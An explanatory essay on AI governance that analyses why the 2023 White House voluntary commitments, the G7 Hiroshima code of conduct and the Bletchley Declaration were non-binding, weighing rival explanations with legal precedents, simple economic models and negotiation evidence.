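# Why the 2023 agreements on frontier AI were non-binding

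## The three agreements of 2023 and what made them non-binding

Three texts published between July and November 2023 set out how governments wanted the world to handle the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They are the White House voluntary commitments, a set of pledges by American AI companies; the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies wrote for AI developers; and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in England. None of the three creates a legal duty, even though the governments at Bletchley spoke of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The reason governments chose non-binding texts is disputed.

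### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than six months later, in May 2023, the G7 leaders (of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union) discussed AI at their summit in Hiroshima. Governments were "under pressure to move quickly", according to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), and OpenAI's chief executive had told US lawmakers that same week that regulating AI was essential. In their communiqué of 20 May (reproduced in part in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting*, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in 2023), the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group called the Hiroshima AI process. The group was to hold discussions on generative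 AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) by the end of the year.

The United States finished its text first. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the pledges in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In the same document the Biden administration promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". When the G7 code came out, Inflection welcomed it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as a way to extend the July commitments beyond the United States.

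The G7 released that code on 30 October, a little over five months after the Hiroshima summit. On the same day, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that gave federal agencies legally binding instructions. The European Union was also finalising its AI Act, a binding law, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* pointed out at the time. On 1 November, the first day of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the countries attending agreed the Bletchley Declaration, about eleven months after the release of ChatGPT.

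### What counted as frontier AI

All three texts are about frontier AI, the field's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They define its boundaries differently, and the differences are larger than they look.

The White House commitments that concern particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Those commitments therefore left out the leading models that the companies had already released.

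*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) sets a slightly lower threshold than the American definition. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. It therefore included GPT-4, which the American definition left out. "Today" is also ambiguous. It could mean November 2023, in which case a great many later models qualify, or the day of reading, in which case the threshold rises as the technology advances.

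The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes the systems it covers only as "the most advanced AI systems". None of the three texts sets a measurable threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training. A developer with a model about as good as the leaders' could have argued that the texts applied to it or that they did not.

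### Who promised what to whom

The party making the promise changes from one text to the next, although people often list the three together as if they were successive drafts of one agreement.

In July the companies made eight commitments to the US government. They promised, for example, to test new models before major public releases, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. The government promised the companies nothing in return, though it announced that it would continue pursuing legislation.

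Governments wrote the G7 code and addressed it to developers. They invited universities, civil society groups and public bodies, as well as firms, to endorse it. The code consists of eleven actions that the governments "call on" these organisations to take. A few sentences are worded as though the developers had already agreed ("organizations commit to"), although in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued the same day, the leaders were still asking developers to commit. The governments themselves agreed only to review the text from time to time and to develop proposals for monitoring.

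The Bletchley Declaration was an agreement between governments. The UK Government (2023) described it as "a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks", and most of the declaration fits that description. The signatories affirm, recognise, note and welcome. They come closest to a promise when they "resolve" to sustain their cooperation on frontier risks and to support an international network of scientific research. They offer companies only encouragement and a statement that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety.

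Whether someone has broken a commitment therefore depends on which agreement is under discussion. If Microsoft had stopped testing its new models in August 2023, it would have broken its promise to the White House. A developer that ignores the G7 code has broken no promise if it never endorsed the code. Only a government can fail to meet the commitments in the Bletchley Declaration.

The G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration are agreements between governments, but the White House commitments are pledges by seven companies. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works to clarify international law, is currently drafting conclusions on non-binding international agreements. In May 2026 its drafting committee provisionally defined such an agreement as a written agreement between states, between international organisations, or between the two, that "as such" creates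 no rights or obligations under international law. The committee's chair, Fife (2026), explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the members struck out the words "other entities" because readers could have taken them to include private bodies. The companies' pledges fall outside that definition. The binding alternative to the Bletchley Declaration was therefore a treaty, whereas the binding alternative to the White House commitments was an American statute or regulation, which needs no foreign government's consent.

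### What "binding" means

A text is binding when it creates a legal duty, so that failing to do what it requires breaks the law. A non-binding instrument is a written agreement or pledge whose makers do not intend it to create legal duties. Lawyers call such declarations, codes and guidelines soft law when their makers still want them to guide behaviour.

Whether an agreement between states is legally binding depends on what they intended. Under the drafting committee's method, a statement in the text that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that the states did not intend to be bound, though other provisions can contradict it. If there is no such statement, the method considers all the other evidence together, case by case. The title does not settle the matter. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has treated a "memorandum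 of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty.

The G7 code is clearly non-binding, since its first sentence contains the words "voluntary guidance". The Bletchley Declaration has no such clause, so its status depends on how the governments drafted it. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) describes the usual signs of legal status. In a treaty, "shall" generally marks a legal obligation and "should" a recommendation, while verbs such as "recognize" express a shared opinion. This wording matters enough that the last question negotiators settled at the 2015 Paris climate conference concerned a single "shall" that had slipped in where they had meant "should". Treaties also carry final clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. The Bletchley Declaration contains no "shall" and no final clauses, so it is clearly non-binding too.

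Legal duty is easily confused with precision (how exactly a text states what somebody has to do), enforcement (whether a court or a sanction backs the text), and compliance (whether people do what it says). Bodansky distinguishes legal character from precision and enforcement, and observes that many legally binding international agreements, perhaps most, provide no route to a court and little enforcement of any kind.

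The duty to disarm under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a legal obligation can have little practical effect. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it does not specify a year, a number of warheads or who must call the talks. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, once a site for extensive nuclear testing, took the United Kingdom to the International Court of Justice for breaching the obligation. The court never ruled on the alleged breach. According to its *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided that the court had no jurisdiction because no legal dispute had existed between the two countries when the case began. The parties' own reviews of the treaty have not made up for this lack of enforcement.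 *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) recounts that the review conference ended in deadlock in May 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022, each time over a single regional issue.

In banking, by contrast, a non-binding agreement was exact and widely adopted. The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and banking supervisors whose decisions "do not have legal force", according to its *Charter*. Its July 1988 accord called for international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier loans count for more) by the end of 1992. According to the committee's official history, virtually every country with active international banks introduced the framework, and by September 1993 the large international banks of its member countries were meeting the minimum.

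The comparison is imperfect because the committee expects its members to write its standards into national rules, so national law did bind the banks, even though the agreement among supervisors had no legal force. The supervisors also had direct authority over the banks, while few of the governments at Bletchley had comparable authority over AI developers. Still, the accord shows that a non-binding text can be precise and that people can obey it. The three AI texts contain nothing like the accord's 8 per cent ratio, which an outsider could check, but this lack of precision does not follow from their legal status.

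The Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015) points out that reporting and review make poor performance more visible, and so more damaging to reputations, whether or not the norm is law. The White House document leaves reporting to the companies. The G7 governments promised monitoring tools but created none in 2023. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by a civil society group, a voluntary reporting scheme for the code opened only in February 2025, under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 25 organisations had published reports by May 2026.

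| | White House commitments | G7 Hiroshima code | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July 2023 | 30 October 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
| Makers | Seven AI companies | G7 governments and the EU | 28 countries and the EU |
| Addressees | The US government and the public | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems | The participating governments themselves |
| Legal status | Voluntary pledge, with no statute or contract behind it | Voluntary guidance | Political declaration, not a treaty |
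| Monitoring | No outside body; companies report on themselves | Promised in the text; OECD reporting scheme from 2025 | None |
| Stated end point | When regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | No date; for use while governments develop "more enduring" rules | None; a plan to meet again in 2024 |

### Five candidate explanations

Why did governments that saw the risks as urgent respond with non-binding agreements? Different parties made the agreements, so an explanation that fits the company pledges may not fit the declaration between states. More than one explanation can also hold for the same agreement.

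Discussion of why the agreements were non-binding centers on three main explanations. The shallow-consensus explanation is that the parties agreed on wording but not on duties, or cared too little about the matter to accept any. The speed explanation is that binding rules would have taken years and governments wanted something within months. The preparation explanation is that governments meant the texts as a first stage and expected binding rules to replace them.

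There are also two rival explanations. The legal-power explanation is that the bodies behind the texts had no power to make binding rules. The company-preference explanation is that the non-binding form suited the AI companies, which preferred pledges to law and hoped to delay or shape legislation.

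## Why governments and companies choose non-binding agreements

Governments constantly use non-binding agreements, so the 2023 texts were not unusual in form. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, called informal agreements "the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied". Lipson's category is wider than the written non-binding texts discussed here, since it runs from simple oral deals to detailed executive agreements. Still, any explanation of the 2023 texts has to start from the fact that most cooperation between states happens without a treaty.

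### How common non-binding agreements are

American practice matters most here, because all seven companies that made the July pledges are American and a treaty without the United States would not have covered them. Under Article II of the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes that process as dying slowly for decades while presidents turned to executive agreements, which bind the country without the two-thirds vote. Non-binding agreements now increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. Many of the most consequential American agreements of recent years were non-binding in whole or in significant part.

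It is hard to say exactly what share of US agreements are non-binding. Bradley and colleagues explain that the domestic rules on binding agreements traditionally did not cover non-binding ones, so the executive branch kept no central collection of them and did not report them systematically to Congress or the public. Recent legislation has closed part of this gap, but any count for earlier years is likely to be too low.

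AI follows the general pattern. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and noted that many international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Much domestic policy is also non-binding, even though it needs no foreign government's consent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of frontier AI. It recorded provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these four subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

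That figure comes from a sample that includes strategies, guidance and proposed legislation, so a government that publishes a strategy before it passes a statute will appear to rely mostly on non-binding measures for a while. The data also run to July 2026, well after the agreements they might help explain. Even so, these governments mostly chose non-binding measures at home too, so it is hard to attribute the form of the agreements entirely to the difficulty of international negotiation.

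### What governments gain and give up

States often choose soft law or leave monitoring and dispute resolution out of their agreements. The legal scholar Guzman found this puzzling. International law has few ways to enforce a promise, so one would expect a state that wants to be believed to make its promises as firm as it can.

Binding agreements do have advantages for negotiators. Hathaway points out in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that breaking one can damage a state's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties, even where no court is likely to hear the case. Negotiators may also want domestic courts to enforce the agreement, or want to signal how committed they are.

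Lipson argues that treaties make it more damaging for governments to break their word, which governments do not always want. They may want to avoid a formal and visible national pledge or a fight over ratification, or to reach an agreement quickly and quietly. They may also want to stay free to change the agreement later or leave it.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, an arms treaty, but the US Senate never approved it. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets did the same. President Reagan kept attacking the treaty in public, telling a press conference in May 1982 that it "simply legitimizes an arms race", but he confirmed the promise later that month. He left unclear which parts of the treaty the United States would observe. The informal promise let the administration keep some limits on Soviet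 weapons without having to defend the treaty in the Senate. Governments also use informal agreements for major matters. Lipson notes that one ended the Cuban missile crisis.

The freedom to change course is most valuable when nobody knows which rules will look sensible in two years, as is the case with AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think that legal thresholds based on training compute (the computation used to train a model) may need revising as often as every couple of months. They also report that researchers generally regard model evaluation as an immature science, which cannot yet show that a system is safe. A government that required developers in 2023 to prove their models safe would have been demanding something nobody knew how to do. But a treaty can also allow for revision. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues describe would have its parties meet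 at least once a year to review its compute threshold. Uncertainty is therefore a stronger reason to make rules adjustable than to make them non-binding.

Governments may also disagree about whether an agreement should be binding. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) theorizes that states set up informal bodies, such as the G7, instead of formal ones when domestic constraints prevent them from creating a formal body, or when their negotiators are fairly independent and want to stay so. If states disagree about how formal a body should be, power helps decide whose preference wins. A non-binding text may therefore reflect the wishes of one powerful and reluctant government more than a view that all the signatories shared.

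These motives are plausible, but for a long time there was little evidence for them. Koremenos (2014) knew of no systematic test of Lipson's ideas. The motives also overlap so much that almost any non-binding agreement will fit at least one of them. This makes it easy to explain a case after the event and hard to show that the explanation is wrong.

### Legal form and depth

How "hard" an agreement is is often described on three scales: legal obligation, precision and delegation. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on the others. The Basel accord, for example, is precise but non-binding.

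None of these scales measures how far an agreement requires its parties to do what they would not have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call this depth in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A treaty could be binding, exact and subject to a court while only requiring its parties to carry on as before.

Downs and colleagues argue that a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties were easy to keep. They were answering the "managerial school", a group of scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties even though enforcement is rare, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen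 in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the likelihood that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals chose easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating treaties that they expect to break.

A model of two countries supports this argument. Each starts with a tariff of 100 per cent, and they agree to equal cuts. Each would do better in the short run by keeping its own tariff up while the other cuts, but the other country could then abandon the treaty for a time, and that prospect deters cheating. Two periods of such punishment are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of abandoning the treaty for good can protect a cut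 of only about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs and a 5 per cent interest rate, but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

Several well-known arms agreements look shallow by this measure. The SALT I interim agreement froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing level and let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, which may help explain why an administration that despised the treaty could accept its limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, was highly ambitious, and its parties often broke it. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced.

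Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies only where parties are tempted to cheat. When parties want the same thing and only need to agree on how to do it, as with which side of the road to drive on, an agreement can be useful without enforcement. Some of what governments wanted in 2023 was like this, such as a shared vocabulary for AI risks. But developers would be tempted to cheat on an agreement to delay a profitable model until it passes its tests, because a developer that skips the delay gains on its rivals.

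Measuring an agreement's depth requires estimating what the parties would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines: the situation when the parties signed, and the trend before they signed. In a fast-moving field, the two can give opposite answers. Suppose a company had been doubling its spending on safety tests every year and then pledged to double it again the next year. The pledge looks deep compared with what the company was spending when it signed, but it adds nothing to the existing trend.

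Legal form can also affect how much an agreement demands. A government that is about to accept a legal duty closely examines what the duty would require, and may insist on weaker content in exchange for a binding form. The same government might accept a demanding target in a text that creates no legal duty. Negotiators who want real changes in behaviour can therefore have good reason to give up the binding form. The fair comparison for a non-binding text is the treaty that the same governments would actually have signed, which might have been binding but required almost nothing.

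### Pledges under threat of regulation

The White House commitments came from companies, which may accept a duty that no law imposes on them because they fear a law that would cost them more. Economists who study voluntary environmental agreements have a simple model of this choice.

Suppose that a law would cost a firm an amount *L*, and that without a pledge the law has a probability *p* of passing. Suppose also that making the pledge removes the threat entirely. The expected cost of refusing is then *p* × *L*, so a firm that cares only about expected cost will accept any pledge whose cost *C* satisfies

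*C* ≤ *p* × *L*.

Suppose the law would cost the firm 100. If the law has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the firm will accept a pledge that costs up to 30. If the chance is 5 per cent, it will accept one that costs up to 5. An official who badly wants strict rules but faces a deadlocked legislature can therefore get only a weak pledge. Because the weakness comes from the legislature, it is little evidence of how seriously the official takes the problem.

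In practice a pledge seldom removes the threat altogether. The Biden administration said in July 2023 that it would go on pursuing legislation. If a pledge only lowers the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the firm still bears some risk of the law after signing, and the condition becomes

*C* ≤ (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

A pledge that cuts the chance of the law from 30 to 20 per cent is worth at most 10 to the firm, a third of the earlier figure. Firms can also free-ride, because a lower chance of legislation benefits every firm in the industry, including those that pledged nothing. A government can reduce this problem by dealing with a few large firms that have the most to lose from the law.

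The model is seriously limited because in it *C* is the cost of keeping the pledge, but nobody enforces a voluntary commitment, and the firm may not keep it. If honouring a pledge in full would cost 90, a firm that plans to do a third of what it promised expects to pay 30, and will sign when the law has a 30 per cent chance of passing. Demanding language in a pledge is therefore poor evidence that the threat of a law was strong or that the firm meant to keep its promise. A firm may also pledge to do what it already does, which costs nothing, so it would sign even without the threat of a law.

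The threat of legislation can also fade after the firm has signed. If the chance of legislation falls from 30 to 5 per cent, the pledge is worth only a sixth as much to the firm, and only concern for its reputation gives it a reason to do the rest of what it pledged. If the threat produced the pledges of 2023, one would expect companies to have done less to fulfil them whenever legislation became less likely.

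### The five explanations as arguments

The shallow-consensus explanation assumes that the parties agreed on words but not on duties (or cared too little to accept any), and that parties in this position do not make binding agreements. Citing the vagueness of the texts as proof of the first premise is circular, because the disagreement is supposed to explain the vagueness. Governments might also have been vague because they did not yet know what to require. The second premise conflicts with the history of arms control, where states that agreed on very little have repeatedly signed binding texts that required very little of them. A shallow consensus alone therefore predicts weak content but not legal form. Explaining the form requires the further claim that a treaty would have been more trouble than such weak content was worth.

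In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a Basic Principles Agreement meant to set out the rules of the superpowers' relationship. It was vague, and it wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence. Lipson cites the political scientist Alexander George, who called elements of it "a pseudoagreement".

Speed can explain why a first text was non-binding, but not why a government would stop there. On this account, governments wanted a text within months, a binding one would have taken years, and they cared more about having something soon. But a government can publish a declaration and work on a treaty at the same time. Several were already negotiating a binding treaty on AI in 2023 through the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, which adopted it in May 2024. The governments also set the deadlines themselves. The G7 leaders asked for discussions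 by the end of 2023, and the British government picked the date of its own summit, so part of the hurry was a choice that itself needs explaining. Some binding rules can also be made quickly, such as President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the very largest models to report to the government.

The preparation explanation is that the drafters expected binding rules to follow and chose a non-binding text to help bring them about, for instance by giving officials common terms and some practice in using them. A sentence about future rules is weak evidence of this, because a government that only wants to look as though it will legislate could include the same sentence. It is also doubtful that a non-binding text helps. In the regulatory-threat model, firms make pledges to make legislation less likely, and a minister who can point to a pledge has one less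 reason to spend time on a bill. A first stage can also be binding, as with a framework convention, which is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements.

A lack of legal power does not fully explain why the texts were non-binding. The G7 as a body cannot make binding rules, but its members are states that can conclude treaties. They chose to work through a forum without legal powers, and Roger's work suggests that such choices depend on what governments want and what constrains them at home. The explanation is stronger for the White House, because a president cannot pass a statute and Congress may refuse to. Even so, an official who cannot legislate need not settle for a pledge. That official can send the legislature a bill, use powers that existing statutes already grant, or do both while the pledge is in force.

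The remaining explanation is that companies preferred pledges to law and that governments chose the non-binding form for this reason. The head of OpenAI told US lawmakers in May 2023 that regulation was essential, which counts against the claim that companies preferred pledges. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, since a company can favour regulation in general and fight every particular bill, or welcome a law that burdens its smaller rivals more than itself. The claim that this preference influenced governments is harder to defend. The July pledges required the companies' consent, so their preferences were bound to matter, but the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration needed no company's signature. If the need for ratification and a short deadline would have led to a non-binding text anyway, the companies' preferences did not cause that outcome.

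### Why the non-binding form is weak evidence

If serious governments would often have chosen non-binding agreements too, the non-binding form of the 2023 texts is only weak evidence that governments were not serious, although critics sometimes treat it as proof.

Call an agreement serious if its parties were willing to accept substantial duties and carry them out, and shallow if they were not. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the two kinds are equally likely to begin with. Suppose also that all the parties face the same short deadline and the same trouble with ratification, so that 95 per cent of serious agreements and 99 per cent of shallow ones come out non-binding. An observer then learns that a particular text is non-binding. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is serious are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the two percentages:

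1 × (0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.96.

The probability that the agreement is serious has gone from 50 per cent to 49 per cent, and the observer has learned almost nothing.

The observer would have learned much more from a binding text. On the same numbers, 5 per cent of serious agreements and 1 per cent of shallow ones are binding, so a binding agreement is five times as likely to be serious as shallow, a probability of 83 per cent. Verdier gives a reason for this difference in *The dilemma of informal governance*. A state can show that it is sincere by accepting difficulties in advance, such as a hard ratification fight, or by making a commitment that it would suffer for breaking. Informal agreements spare governments these burdens, but also remove the usual means of telling a sincere partner from an insincere one.

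The result depends on the constraints the parties faced. Suppose instead that they had several years and no difficulty with ratification, and that only 40 per cent of serious agreements but 90 per cent of shallow ones were non-binding. Learning that an agreement was non-binding would then lower the probability that it was serious from 50 to about 31 per cent. An observer can infer more from an agreement's form when governments were free to choose another one, so agreements that the same governments made with more time are useful for comparison.

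### Observations that separate the explanations

If the legal form settles so little, the evidence has to come from features that the rival explanations predict differently.

The most direct way to test the shallow-consensus explanation is to look at how much the parties agreed to do. A text that committed them to something burdensome and new would be strong evidence against the explanation. A text that committed them to little would be weaker evidence for it, because exact duties take time to negotiate, so haste also produces vague wording. If companies signed to head off a law, they should generally have pledged more when the law seemed more likely.

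If the non-binding agreements were meant to prepare for binding rules, the parties had a reason to write down when the agreements would lapse or what would replace them. The July pledges last until regulation arrives, but the parties face no consequence if it never does. A fixed date by which the parties must either produce binding rules or explain their failure would be better evidence of preparation, since missing it would embarrass them.

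The powers of a follow-up body can also indicate whether the parties are preparing for a binding treaty. A permanent body with staff and instructions to draft one would suggest that they are, but an agreement to meet again is little evidence either way. Even a new technical institute may mean little, because Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings.

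A government that was drafting a law on the same subject while negotiating a non-binding text evidently thought the subject important enough for legal duties. This counts against the shallow-consensus explanation for that government, though not for its partners. It supports the preparation explanation only if the two projects were connected. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, long before the Hiroshima summit, so the Act's existence cannot show that the G7 code was written to prepare for it. A later law that adopted the code's provisions or built on its reporting would be better evidence.

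Evidence about who resisted binding language would be the most valuable, but it is also the hardest to get. If several governments struck out firmer wording, that would favour the shallow-consensus explanation. If companies lobbied to remove it, that would favour the company-preference explanation. If the drafters' own lawyers advised that they lacked the authority, the cause was a lack of legal power. Or nobody may have proposed binding language, because everyone knew there was no time for it or no authority to adopt it. Drafts and lobbying records could show which of these happened, but governments choose informal agreements partly to negotiate quietly, and the records may stay closed for decades.

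The signatories' later actions, once they were able to legislate, are easier to observe. A deadline in November 2023 cannot explain inaction in 2025, and national parliaments have the power to pass laws. Governments that had been short of time, or had meant the agreements as a first step, should have moved on to binding rules when they got the chance. If they did not, a shallow consensus or the influence of companies becomes a more likely explanation. This test is less reliable where the government changed. If an administration took office in 2025 and dropped its predecessor's plans, its decision is poor evidence of what the negotiators intended in 2023. The most useful cases are governments that stayed in office with a majority that could have passed a law.

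## The White House voluntary commitments

Company preference is more likely to have decided the form of the White House commitments than that of any other 2023 text, because the commitments needed the companies' consent. Officials discussed the pledges publicly while still negotiating them, so there is fairly direct evidence of the officials' reasons.

### The eight promises and the models they covered

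Seven companies signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The companies made promises on eight subjects. Five of the promises apply only to models covered by a scope clause. The first promise involves red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

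| Subject | What the companies promised | Scope clause applies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for weapons risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | Yes |
| Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards and information on risks | No |
| Model weights | Restrict access to unreleased weights and run a programme to detect insider threats | Yes |
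| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme | Yes |
| AI-generated content | Watermark audio and images or record their origin, and build tools to detect them | Yes |
| Public reporting | Publish each major new model's capabilities, limits, safety tests and social risks | Yes |
| Research on social risks | Study bias, privacy and safety, and protect children | No |
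| Social benefit | Develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education | No |

The companies promised to test their models and report on them, but not to act on the results. If a company found that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could report the finding and still release the model. Ee and O'Brien pointed out this gap in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a 2023 post for the research organisation GovAI. They also noticed that the commitments contain no rule on when a company should let anyone download a model's weights. Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant, so a common rule would have required some of the seven companies to change how they did business. Disagreement among the companies explains this omission better than haste does, since the question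 was well known and a rule would have fitted in one sentence.

The July scope clause covered only models more powerful than any then released. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September list for new signatories, instead covers models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". The change makes little difference for the industry leader but a large one for a company whose best model is well behind GPT-4. Under the July clause, such a company could have released several better models without having to test any of them, but the September clause covers its next improvement. Neither version covers a model that is weaker overall than its predecessors but more dangerous in one field, such as a small model that specialises in biology.

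The September list covered more models but committed the companies to less. They agreed to red-team for the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to test and share information in ways that respected privacy laws and their existing contracts. The list also added that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Some flexibility was reasonable, because several of the newcomers were not mainly model developers. Wang and colleagues thought it inappropriate to ask for stronger security around model weights from companies that largely do not develop models.

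### How officials and companies arrived at the text

The talks began in April 2023, when Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to discuss cybersecurity. She urged them to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. In May President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and told them that the industry was responsible for making its products safe. The companies asked for another meeting on cybersecurity threats, and the White House held one.

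By early June the two sides were working on a text. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said in a podcast interview that the companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now". Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023), which reported the interview, added that the approach was voluntary partly because of concern that the regulatory process would be too slow. This is good evidence for the speed explanation because it dates from six weeks before the announcement, when officials had no finished text to defend yet. Zients gave a similar reason in July, when Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) quoted him as saying the lesson of social media was that "we've got to move fast".

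It is harder to establish who wanted which promise. The watermarking commitment matches Neuberger's request in April, so the companies did not write the list alone. But officials did not get everything they might have liked. In an August interview carried in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, was asked whether any of the commitments had been harder to get. She did not name one, but replied that market realities limited how far individual companies could go. A company that delayed a model for extra tests would have lost ground to rivals that did not.

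Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, one of the signatories, proposed that the United States require every buyer of Nvidia's AI chips to accept at least the voluntary commitments, Fortune (2023) reported. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, he said some of the commitments should become law. When asked which, he first named audits of the size of companies' latest models, a measure that is not in the July commitments.

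Other companies also endorsed regulation, though they meant different things by it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported a licensing regime for highly capable models and a national registry of high-risk systems. Licensing might also have suited Microsoft commercially. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared such rules would favour rich companies that had started early. Meta's Nick Clegg said the voluntary commitments "create a model for other governments to follow", according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), which suggests he was content for them to remain voluntary.

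The companies therefore did not all prefer pledges to law, but each preferred this pledge to no deal, or it would not have signed. The text had to be acceptable to Meta as well as Microsoft, so it is probably weaker than what the most willing company would have accepted alone.

### What the White House could have required

In July 2023 the White House had no evident legal power to make a company test a model before releasing it. Zients told Axios that the administration needed legislation to get "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". The administration's later behaviour is consistent with this, though Zients had a reason to stress its lack of power because he wanted Congress to grant more. The executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. The administration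 used it to make AI companies disclose information, but not to make them get approval for their models. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Republicans and the industry thought even this was an overreach.

The Act was already more than seventy years old in July, so the administration could have invoked it then. A lack of legal power is a good explanation for why testing was voluntary, but not for why the companies' disclosures to the government were. The disclosures were more plausibly voluntary because an order takes time to draft. Officials were already preparing one in July and wanted something to announce in the meantime.

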